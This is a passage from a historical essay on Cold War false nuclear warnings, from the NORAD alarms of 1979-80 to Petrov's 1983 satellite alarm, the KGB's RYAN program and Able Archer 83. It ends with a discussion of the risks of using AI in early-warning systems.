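Brown assured Carter that the same thing could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned. But test data entered the live system twice more the following spring, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On March 5 the computer of a new radar, still in trials, treated a simulated target as real. On March 6 an operator in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, set a switch to the wrong position and sent test data out as genuine. Staff recognized both errors at once. A general was supervising each test,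 and NORAD had told the other command posts about the second 72 hours in advance. The attempt to keep simulated data off the live system had failed, but this did no harm because people were expecting a test.

### Moscow's complaint

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to Carter on November 14. He called the false alert "fraught with a tremendous danger" and was especially troubled by press reports that top American leaders had known nothing about it at the time. The Pentagon and Brzezinski's office took charge of the reply. They called the Soviet message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply's wording was gratuitously insulting. He told his colleagues that such false alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by their complacency.

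It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the American alert before the newspapers reported it. If it did, Soviet officers would have seen fighters and the president's command aircraft take off for no apparent reason. After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. A defense official replied that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

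### The call to Brzezinski

In the best-known story about these alarms, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him the Soviet Union has launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski knows the president will have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation, so he waits for confirmation. Odom calls again to say the number is 2,200. Brzezinski does not wake his wife, since he expects everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski plans to call Carter, Odom calls a third time and says the other warning systems show nothing. The story comes from a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, who had heard it from Brzezinski.

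Historians disagree about the date of the call. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated it to November 9, 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. The missile counts fit June better. That night the screens in Nebraska showed 200 missiles and, six minutes later, another 2,020, which is close to what Gates remembered and far from the 1,400 of November. A note by Odom also places him on the Pentagon's June conference call. But Gates blamed the alarm on exercise tapes, which fits only November.

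Odom had a similar experience on October 3, 1979. He told Brzezinski that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom 1979), that the Pentagon had connected him at four in the morning to a conference about a single submarine missile that a West Coast radar had reported off Oregon. He listened to NORAD repeat its "high confidence" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed. Brzezinski or Gates may have merged two or even three of these episodes. The calls probably took place in some form, but the only source for the exact dialogue is a secondhand account published many years later.

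### June 3, 1980, minute by minute

A small version of the next failure occurred on May 28, 1980. The Nebraska display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the alternate center in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began to look for the cause.

Pavel Podvig, an analyst of nuclear forces, used three documents to reconstruct what followed on June 3: the Senate report, a memo Brown sent to Carter four days later, and a NORAD talking paper from the National Security Archive, *3/6 June False Indications*. The documents differ by about a minute on when it began. In Eastern time, the sequence was roughly as follows.

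| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:21 a.m. | The Pentagon display shows missiles that pose no threat to North America, then clears within seconds. |
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command's display shows two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Its staff call NORAD, which has no sign of a launch. |
| 2:27 | The duty controller in Nebraska sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines. |
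| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. |
| 2:29 | With the display clear, the crews receive orders to shut down their engines but stay aboard. |
| 2:31 | The Nebraska display shows 2,020 land-based missiles. |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon display shows 200 submarine missiles. |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon duty officer opens a missile display conference. A display soon shows 220 land-based missiles that have supposedly landed already. |
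| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false. |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference. |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no threat. |
| 2:57 | The conference ends. |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert. |

The episode lasted 33 minutes, slightly longer than a missile takes to fly from Russia to the United States. The Pentagon took 14 minutes to convene even the lowest-level conference, about the flight time of a missile from a nearby submarine. The officers had concluded much earlier that the data were wrong, but they needed the full half hour to get the organization to act on that conclusion.

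The order to start engines followed from standing instructions, which required the duty officer in Nebraska to alert the bombers and tankers on *any* indication of a missile attack, whatever the sensors showed. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent, since bombers need every available minute to escape and crews can shut down an engine as easily as they start it. Schelling's case for forces that can survive an attack supports them up to a point, but starting the engines is harmless only if the other side doesn't see it or doesn't mind.

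The Pentagon officer's decision to raise the level of the conference nine minutes after NORAD had called the data false is harder to explain. Hart and Goldwater wrote that he did it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous and asks why nobody closed the matter before the first conference. Whatever the officer intended, the higher level came with its own checklist. Under that checklist, the Pacific Command's aircraft took off, and it stayed up for several hours. The president's command aircraft taxied into position for takeoff at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington but held there.

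Air Force personnel later gave the senators three reasons for disbelieving the screens. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the screens at different command posts showed different things. Officers had fewer ways to recognize the more realistic error in November. That false attack was a carefully written scenario and the same warning went out to everyone, so only the lack of sensor detections would have helped.

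### The chip and the test message

On June 3 NORAD's analysis was correct. The fault was in a device that put the results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent these posts filler messages to check that its lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent integrated circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so one post might see 2 missiles while another saw 200 or none.

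NORAD had no display of what it was sending and no program to compare outgoing messages with the data behind them. Its staff could truthfully tell Strategic Air Command in Nebraska that they saw nothing while their own equipment was sending reports of thousands of missiles. This is the kind of accident Perrow described. The line check was meant to make the system more reliable, but because its test messages used the same format as real warnings, a fault in one cheap part could produce a false warning of nuclear attack.

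NORAD returned its computers to their June 3 configuration to find the fault, and the error recurred on the afternoon of June 6. The Nebraska screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Maryland center 2,020 and the Pentagon six. Two minutes later, Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start engines. The Pentagon opened a display conference. Three and a half minutes after the first false reading, NORAD formally declared that there was no threat. Odom reported in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that this time the officers kept the call below the level of a threat assessment conference and the president's aircraft did not move. Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to stand down, even though the same error had occurred three days earlier.

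The diagnosis was still incomplete. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Podvig notes that stray 2s do not explain a display of six missiles, or the 9,000 that appeared in May. But the remedies did not require knowing exactly how the chip had failed. NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled a warning, added automatic checks, and installed a display of outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's reports with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

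Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had recognized the machines' warnings as false. The GAO thought the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Sagan, who treats the episodes as normal accidents, objected that by blaming a chip or a tape, officials avoided asking why the system let such small faults spread so far. He also argued that the outcome might have been worse if the false warning had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if relations had been tenser.

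The first of Sagan's conditions was nearly met. On March 15, 1980, eleven weeks before the June alarms, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands also led to a threat assessment conference. One missile's possible paths covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. If the chip had failed that night, the sensors would have shown real launches, and the officers would have lost their best reason to stay calm. Hart and Goldwater are right that nobody came close to ordering a launch in June, but their confidence in human judgment rests on cases in which the sensors plainly contradicted the screen.

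Brown told Carter to be prepared for another, unrelated malfunction, and relied on what he called "human safeguards" to contain it. Five years later Bowsher (1985), the head of the GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that false events had not stopped.

### An opaque screen in the same room

Podvig drew a lesson about AI from the false warning of June 1980. The officers could see from the satellites and radars that no attack was under way, yet they gave considerable weight to a display of random numbers. If the display had instead shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system, a call to NORAD might have settled nothing, because the people there might not have known how the system reached its result. He concluded that having a person in the loop guarantees little when that person has to follow checklists that don't include the option of distrusting the system.

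This argument is persuasive about one kind of failure. Two of the three clues that the officers used on June 3 depended on the data being visibly absurd. An AI assessment would probably be coherent, and if every command post used the same model, every post would see the same mistake. As in November 1979, the officers would have only the direct sensor data to contradict the screen. If the model also interpreted the sensor data, they would lose that check too.

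Bowsher testified that NORAD and the other command posts used different computers and programs, which could assess identical data differently. The Air Force saw this as a defect and had removed about half of the differences by 1985. Such differences make it harder to run a war from several headquarters, but they also make the programs less likely to share a bug.

More automation in the right place would have prevented the June alarms. A simple program that compared each outgoing message with the data behind it would have caught the false numbers before they left Cheyenne Mountain, and NORAD added such checks afterward. Engineers can test such a program thoroughly because its task is narrow and has a definite right answer, unlike the task of deciding whether an unfamiliar pattern is an attack. Podvig thinks the layout of the network and the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at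 any minute did more than the choice of technology to shape what people did that night.

### How much a single alarm is worth

Duty officers often dealt with warnings that came to nothing. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Officers called these conferences for harmless detections, such as heat sources that resembled a missile's exhaust, and for changes in the position or setup of the sensors. Another 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, or about 100 a year, dealt with possible threats to North America. NORAD also estimated that its computers and communications equipment produced false information two or three times a year, though it had kept no records of this before June 1980.

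These figures allow a rough calculation of how likely an alarm is to be real. The probabilities used here are illustrative and do not come from any warning center. Suppose that sensors detect 100 possibly threatening events a year, that 1 percent of them lead to a serious false alarm, or one a year, and that the system detects 99 percent of real attacks. If *q* is the chance of an attack in a given year and *f* is the number of false alarms a year, the probability that an alarm is real is 0.99*q* / (0.99*q* + *f*).

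| | Chance of attack 1 in 1,000 a year | Chance of attack 1 in 20 a year |
|---|---|---|
| One false alarm a year | 0.1% | 5% |
| One false alarm every ten years | 1% | 33% |

If a warning system produces one false alarm a year, even an officer who thinks the times are very dangerous should expect 19 alarms in 20 to be false. Improving the system tenfold, perhaps with AI that is better at distinguishing sunlight from rocket exhaust, makes each alarm considerably more believable. That is the purpose of the improvement, but it also changes how people are likely to respond.

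The expected number of mistaken launches a year is the number of false alarms a year, *f*, multiplied by the probability that leaders act on a false alarm. If the old system produces one false alarm a year and leaders act on 1 in 1,000 of them, a mistaken launch happens once in 1,000 years on average. If the new system produces a tenth as many false alarms but leaders act on 1 in 50, a mistaken launch happens once in 500 years, which is double the risk. With a tenth as many false alarms, the new system is riskier than the old one whenever leaders are more than ten times as likely to act on each alarm.

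An increase of that size could occur even if leaders were sensible. Cutting false alarms tenfold multiplies by ten the odds that any given alarm is real. If leaders' readiness to act rises in proportion to those odds, it cancels the benefit of having fewer false alarms.

A leader who follows a fixed rule could do even worse. Suppose he fires once the chance of an enemy attack passes one in four, as in the example drawn from Schelling's comparison. If a warning means a 5 percent chance of attack, he waits. If a better warning system raises that chance to 33 percent, he fires, and a false alarm that would have been harmless starts a war. With forces that could survive an attack, he could wait in both cases.

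The record of 1979 and 1980 does not show how much a warning system's accuracy affects crews' trust in it. Frequent small alarms may have helped, since they gave crews almost daily practice in looking for a second source before believing the first. Crews would lose that practice if software filtered out the small alarms without telling them.

The example also leaves out the faults that caused the worst alarms. In two of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and early 1980, sensors had picked up something real: a decaying rocket body in low orbit in October and the Soviet exercise in March. Test data and a bad chip caused the other two, so better recognition of missiles would not have prevented them.

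### Estimates of the yearly risk

Several researchers have used NORAD's false alarms to estimate the likelihood of inadvertent nuclear war, which they define as a war that begins when leaders respond to an attack that isn't happening. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains the method, which engineers use for nuclear power plants and spacecraft. An analyst breaks a disaster that has never occurred into a chain of smaller events, some of which have occurred, and estimates the probability of each. Hellman thinks the method is promising for nuclear deterrence but would need much more research.

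*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) modeled the sequence from alarm to launch during a superpower crisis. It found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning. If they did, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. This estimate applies only to states that have adopted launch on warning, and it does not measure how often crises happen.

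*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how often a false alarm could lead to a nuclear launch. Its model is based on the American false alarms of 1977 to 1983 and on the assumption that Russian systems behave in much the same way. It multiplies the rate of serious false alarms by the chance that officers would refer one to the national leadership and by the chance that the leaders would then launch. Because most of these numbers are uncertain, a computer repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing values from plausible ranges.

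| Assumption | Mean yearly risk | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch on a false alarm in calm or in crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might launch on a false alarm only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The range in the upper row is so wide that it is consistent with almost any opinion about the risk. Over fifty years, a yearly risk of 0.02 percent means about a 1 percent chance of war, and a yearly risk of 7 percent means about a 97 percent chance.

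The published estimates are similar, but they support one another less than this suggests. Wallace and colleagues' figure of 50 percent per severe crisis equals 1 percent a year if such a crisis comes once in fifty years, the central value that Barrett and colleagues took from Hellman. This matches Barrett and colleagues' crisis-only mean, but they built on the 1986 model and reused its data, so the match is not independent confirmation. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, put the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years above 50 percent, also roughly 1 percent a year, but that figure includes crises and conventional wars that turn nuclear without any false alarm.

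The results depend heavily on how leaders would respond to a warning, and there is almost no evidence about that. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues found one relevant case. In 1995 Russian leaders received a warning about a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American submarine missile, and they did not retaliate. Barrett and colleagues used that case to estimate an average chance of one in three that leaders would launch the next time. They found no case for a crisis, so they allowed any probability between zero and one. A reader who thinks leaders would nearly always wait could divide the results by ten or a hundred without contradicting any fact in the paper.

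The time available for a decision matters nearly as much. In the model, officers need about three and a half minutes on average to resolve a doubtful signal, though some signals take much longer. If *y* is that average and *w* is the time before leaders must decide, the chance that a signal is still unresolved at the deadline is *e*^(−*w*/*y*). American leaders who expect to fire on warning have about 20 minutes if the apparent attack comes from Russian soil, and only 0.3 percent of signals would last that long. If it comes from a submarine, they have about three and a quarter minutes, and 40 percent of signals would still be unresolved. Russian leaders would have almost no time to decide after an apparent submarine launch.

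This formula gives the clearest quantitative case for automation in warning centers. Software that halved the average time to resolve a signal would reduce that 40 percent to 16 percent. It would not help the Russian leaders in the example, because they have no time to resolve a signal at all.

Crises raise the risk partly because of the warning system's own rules. Drawing on the work of the nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, explain that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about the other side's intentions. Any two of these were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis the intelligence already pointed to war, so a false alarm from either satellites or radars could produce such a warning. NORAD was even prepared to count a sensor's unexplained silence as a sign of attack.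 The cross-check that had protected against the false warnings of November 1979 and June 1980 would therefore have been weakest in a severe crisis.

Barrett and colleagues also found that reducing false alarms lowers the risk by less than one would expect. Their model estimates the chance that officers would refer an alarm to the president from the number of past alarms that they did not refer. Thirty harmless alarms give an estimate of about 3 percent for the next one, while three give 20 percent, because three cases are weaker evidence. Having fewer false alarms therefore raises the estimated chance that each one is referred, which offsets part of the benefit. The result is not evidence about whether officers would trust a better system more.

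The most effective measure tested was keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coasts, which required no change to the warning system. If both countries credibly did this, every missile would take about as long to arrive as one launched from the other's homeland, and the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent. If only one country did, the risk would fall to 0.5 percent.

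## Soviet warning computers and the war scare of 1983

The Soviet Union had its own serious false missile warning three years after the NORAD chip failed, at a worse time. On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people aboard. NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill.

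Two Soviet warning systems of this period misled the people who relied on them. A satellite system mistook sunlight for missiles, and the officer on duty rejected the alarm within minutes. An intelligence program called RYAN gathered signs that the United States was preparing a surprise attack. Its warnings were much harder to disprove than the satellite alarm, because a week without an attack did not show that none was coming.

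### Five missiles that were sunlight

Soviet early-warning satellites followed elongated orbits and viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle. From there, the hot exhaust of a rising missile would stand out against the dark of space. A satellite looking straight down would have had to pick it out against sunlit clouds and ground.

The satellites roughly doubled Soviet leaders' warning time. Radars on the Soviet border could give about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles. That rose to about 30 minutes in 1983, once the satellites covered all the American missile fields, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

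Shortly after midnight on September 26, the computer at the satellite control center south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge that night, had to tell his superiors whether it was real.

It was still daytime over the American missile fields. Geoffrey Forden, Pavel Podvig and Theodore Postol later explained that, a few days after the autumn equinox, the sun, one satellite and the fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. The satellite's shallow viewing angle, which usually kept such reflections out, let them in that night.

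Petrov recalled that a signal had to pass nearly thirty checks before the computer reported a launch. The false alarm was a common-cause failure because all the checks used light collected by the same satellite, so a reflection that looked enough like a rocket could pass every one. The reliability rating measured only how well the signal fitted the program's description of a launch, not whether the designers had thought of this particular alignment of sun and cloud.

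Petrov, an engineer, had helped write the duty officers' instructions, and he knew the system was new and had been rushed into service. He had also learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real American attack, so five made no sense as an opening strike. Operators watching for the launch by other means told him they saw nothing, although the rules gave priority to the computer's reading. He reported a malfunction. In later interviews he put the chances that he was right at about even, and said he was sure only after about twenty minutes had passed and nothing had happened.

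Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not keeping the log during the alarm. Engineers revised the software, and from 1984 the Soviet Union added satellites in geostationary orbit that viewed the same missile fields from another angle. A reflection off a cloud is unlikely to fool satellites in both positions.

### What Petrov's report could have set off

Petrov had no button to launch missiles, although popular accounts say he saved the world by refusing to push one. Only the top political leaders could release the codes that unlocked Soviet missiles, and the board thought that in a very short crisis the decision might fall to Andropov alone. Podvig and other specialists in Soviet forces add that a satellite alarm would have gone through several more people and that radars would also have had to detect the missiles. Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in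 2006 that neither Moscow nor Washington would even consider using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single system's data. But the American specialist Bruce Blair thought that Soviet leaders in 1983 expected an attack and, with only minutes to decide, would probably have believed a report of one.

The board's figures help in judging between these views. If satellites detected a launch 30 minutes before impact and radars detected the missiles 13 minutes before, then for about 17 minutes only the satellites could have provided warning. In exercises, some Soviet silo missiles launched within three minutes of an order. A leader who waited for the radars would therefore still have had about ten minutes to decide, which is also the most the board thought he would have after a confirmed attack. On September 26 the radars would have detected nothing, and the alarm would most likely have been recognized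 as false even if Petrov had reported it as genuine.

That is a good reason to doubt that he personally prevented a war. But the Soviet Union had built the satellites to gain those 17 minutes, and a frightened leadership might have wanted to use that time. At the least, a report that the attack was real would have started preparations that American intelligence could have noticed. Andropov, the Soviet leader, was also in no condition to make a hurried decision, since his kidneys failed in late September.

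### A score for national weakness

Andropov had set up the second warning system, an intelligence operation called RYAN after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Some documents call it VRYAN, adding the word for "sudden". In 1981, when he headed the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, he told its officers that their main task was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy" for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), which published two of his speeches from Ukrainian KGB files, notes that he had no evidence that NATO intended such a strike.

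RYAN had two parts. Officers abroad looked for signs of an attack, and a computer model in Moscow, in use since 1979, compared the overall strength of the two superpowers. The board learned about the model from intelligence sources whose names remain secret. Its database held more than 40,000 weighted items, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labor force, natural resources and currency reserves. Once a month, the KGB sent results to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

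The model gave the United States a fixed value of 100 and expressed Soviet strength as a share of it.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. One source claimed the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. The board found no sign that the model was tied to war plans or that the Politburo had made any plans based on it. It could not establish how much the model influenced the leaders, but the board thought the method would have appealed to them, since almost all had trained as engineers.

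The board did not give the model's formula, but the scale works like the simple ratio 100 × *S*/*U*, where *S* is Soviet strength and *U* is American strength. A score of 45 would fall to 40 if American strength grew by one-eighth while Soviet strength stayed the same. A few years of faster economic growth in the United States could cause that drop even if Washington made no hostile decisions.

The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might be tempted to strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. This calculation did not measure what the American government intended. The arithmetic may have been sound, because the Soviet economy really was falling behind, but the assumption led the model to treat Soviet weakness as a warning of American attack.

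The model also reversed the effect of deterrence. The United States was building new missiles partly to convince Moscow that it could not gain from attacking the West. Each addition to American strength lowered the Soviet score, which under the model's assumptions made an American first strike more likely. This is the security dilemma that Posen described.

### Reports that the London officers did not believe

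In February 1983 the KGB sent its stations in NATO countries a standing order to look for preparations for a nuclear attack. It listed seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Some were sensible, such as watching missile depots and the people who would take part in a nuclear decision. Others involved monitoring the amount of blood in blood banks and the activities of church leaders. A list of requirements for the United States included tracking the movement of gold, fine jewelry and rare paintings.

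Stations had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. According to the board, the KGB had never before required stations to report when they had found nothing.

None of the political officers at the London station who worked on RYAN believed an attack was near. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They suspected the station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demand for them. Much of this account comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence.

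The reports continued anyway. In March 1984 the London chief ordered a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an American base in England. His officers had read about the exercise in a British newspaper, but the station sent the report to Moscow as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance", its first in that form for more than three years. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list. Headquarters praised that report as especially interesting.

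The KGB customarily left out the specific source of a report, and its London officers rarely added context. Moscow therefore wasn't told that the facts came from the morning paper and that the sender thought them unimportant, which would have made the reports less alarming. The board described a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which gave them more reason to worry.

Suppose, for illustration, that analysts in Moscow think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an attack is being prepared, and that a report of a blood drive is 1.5 times as likely if an attack is being prepared as if it is not. One such report barely changes their estimate. But if they treat ten similar reports as independent evidence, they multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, a combined factor of about 58, and the estimated chance rises to about one in 18. If officers would have found and sent the same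 ten reports in any ordinary month, because the order told them to, the reports carry no information about an attack and the chance is still one in a thousand.

Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, wrote in 1984 that RYAN needed revision and that faulty indicators could mislead its users. He wanted constant checks on whether a given development amounted to a crisis.

### Able Archer 83

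NATO held the exercise Able Archer every autumn, at the end of a much larger series of maneuvers called Autumn Forge. Headquarters staffs used it to practice the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the fictional scenario for 1983, according to Miles (2021) in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, a war began in Yemen and spread through Syria and Iran before Soviet forces took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. The board dated the exercise to November 7 to 11. A British intelligence report gives November 2 to 11, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) disputes those dates, citing a US Air Force report from the time.

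For the 1983 exercise, NATO had substantially changed the procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the imaginary forces had been at general alert from the start, but this time messages moved them up from normal readiness one stage at a time. A Soviet listener would have heard unfamiliar messages and a force that appeared to be preparing for war. The board also heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

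Soviet planners had reasons to be suspicious of NATO exercises. Under their own doctrine, they might strike first if NATO was about to use nuclear weapons, and in their war games a NATO surprise attack always began from a large exercise. In its order of February 1983, the KGB had warned its officers to expect an attack to begin this way. A declassified CIA article argues that Soviet leaders wanted RYAN's data less for retaliation than to gain time for their own attack on the new American missile sites.

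The Soviet armed forces took several unusual steps. Most of what is known about them comes from a January 1989 memorandum by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, a former intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe. The State Department printed the memorandum in an official history in 2021 and quietly deleted it in 2025. The National Security Archive then republished it.

On the evening of November 2, according to Perroots, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Each regiment had to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied to all of them, at least 108 aircraft were involved. One squadron asked to leave off its electronic jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. From this, American analysts concluded that it was loading a combination of weapons it had never carried before. In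 Poland, the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

Jones and Hoffman write in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that the aircraft in East Germany carried nuclear bombs. They may well be right, but Perroots's memorandum mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with Poland and refers to a "warload" in East Germany. According to the board's report, helicopters also carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them, and the Soviet military halted all flights except intelligence missions from November 4 to 10, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat.

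Viktor Yesin, then an officer in the strategic rocket forces, later said that his medium-range missiles and other nuclear forces went on combat alert during the NATO exercise and received news of it every six or eight hours. He was fairly sure that the chief of the Soviet General Staff had been in a protected command post at the height of the exercise. But he said they knew it was an exercise, though they could not completely rule out an attack. He also said the tension never reached the level of the Cuban missile crisis, in which he had served.

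### The American general who did nothing

Perroots saw the report of the alert in East Germany on the morning of November 5. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether American aircraft should go to a higher state of readiness. Perroots advised against it, saying that there was "insufficient evidence to justify increasing our real alert posture" and that they would watch what happened. By November 11 the Soviet alert had ended.

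The intelligence about nuclear preparations in Poland reached him only in December. American analysts failed to notice the halt in flying for about a week, partly because it ran into a weekend and then the Soviet holiday of November 7. He also knew nothing of RYAN. He later learned from Gordievsky's account that analysts in Moscow had predicted a Western attack would start from NATO's "State Orange" alert level. NATO was simulating that level when Minter asked his question, so a real American alert would have looked like the next step in the attack Moscow had been told to expect.

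Perroots wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known in November what he learned afterward. His doubt is evidence against the hope that faster and fuller intelligence will keep the peace. A system that showed him the reports from East Germany and Poland together would have given him a more accurate but more frightening picture of Soviet forces. An assessment of why the Soviet forces were acting this way would have helped, but he did not have one. The CIA's reply to his memorandum conceded that another officer in his position might have recommended an alert, with serious consequences.

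Perroots's restraint is a limited model for others. If the Soviet Union really had been about to attack, aircraft left at normal readiness would have been easier to destroy. Perroots could risk waiting because other American forces would have survived, which is the advantage Schelling saw in forces that do not depend on warning.

### How close was war?

American intelligence analysts at first thought the Soviet fear was mostly feigned. In two official estimates in 1984, they concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that talk of it was propaganda against the new missiles in Europe. They pointed out that Moscow had raised the readiness of only selected air units and had not mobilized.

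After more than 75 interviews, the board found these judgments far too confident. It had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviet side, and it concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". It thought some Soviet forces had been preparing to preempt or answer a NATO strike. The board took the secrecy of many of the measures as a sign that the Soviets were either preparing a surprise attack or trying to be ready without provoking one. CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) also concluded that the scare was real.

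The historian Simon Miles disagrees. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he uses archives from the former Eastern bloc to argue that Warsaw Pact observers watched Able Archer calmly and that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" at the time. His claim about RYAN seems to contradict the board, which dated the computer model to 1979, but Miles and the board are partly describing different things. A model that scores national strength can exist for years before a worldwide network for spotting attack preparations works.

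The dates support Miles's account of the network. In October 1983 the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told Wolf only that "a few assignments" had gone to some officers abroad. In early 1984, after Able Archer, the KGB created a new section of 50 officers to process RYAN reports. The reports on Greenham Common and the blood donors, the best evidence of the cycle of fear, also date from 1984, so they cannot have influenced the response to the exercise.

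In interviews, Soviet officials disagreed about how close war had seemed in the early 1980s. Andrian Danilevich, a leading strategist on the General Staff, remembered frightening moments in 1983 but no sense of an immediate threat, and thought the KGB exaggerated what it did not understand. His colleague Gelii Batenin recalled the period as the most tense since 1962 but also did not expect war. But Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the party's Central Committee, said his department regarded the early 1980s as a prewar period and kept someone on duty every night. Dmitry Ustinov, the defense minister, wrote in the newspaper *Pravda* after the exercise that NATO maneuvers were becoming hard to tell from real preparations for an attack. His statement could have been propaganda, but a confidential military journal repeated the point to Soviet officers a few months later.

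The alert is well documented, and it was more than a show of force, since arming some aircraft and grounding the rest were major steps to take for a display that its audience barely noticed. Yet a cautious commander might have ordered every step while believing that the exercise was almost certainly just an exercise. The National Security Archive takes the scare seriously but found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. Parts of the record remain secret, as Unredacted pointed out in reply to the British scholar Gordon Barrass, who considered the episode less frightening than many had claimed. Based on what is known, Miles is probably right that Moscow was not about to attack. The board's worry still holds in a narrower form, because the danger was in how each side might have reacted if Minter had raised his own alert.

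### When a warning model assumes the attack

Petrov's computer had a reasonable task, detecting missile launches, but it reported a launch that had not happened. The remedies for this kind of error are familiar from NORAD. An AI model that recognizes missile launches has the same weakness as the old software if its training data never included an unusual alignment of sun and cloud. A high confidence score is least trustworthy in conditions that the model's designers did not foresee.

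RYAN could mislead even when it worked as designed. Officers found the indicators they had been told to find, and the model computed the ratio it had been built to compute. The flaw was that the list contained only items that could count toward an attack and none that could count against one. A modern system that searches intercepts, news and satellite images for signs of enemy preparations would repeat this mistake on a much larger scale if its developers trained it only on what an attacker does. Officers at the London station found the work tedious and overlooked some deadlines, whereas software would collect data on every blood drive in Britain.

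The same software could have exposed the problem if someone had used it to check the reports. It could have compared the number of blood drives with previous years and shown nothing unusual, or traced several alarming reports to one newspaper story. It could also have recorded each officer's estimate of the danger next to the facts he sent. Those estimates might have been the most valuable information of all, but a program that condensed hundreds of reports into a summary could easily lose them again by leaving out the officers' doubts.

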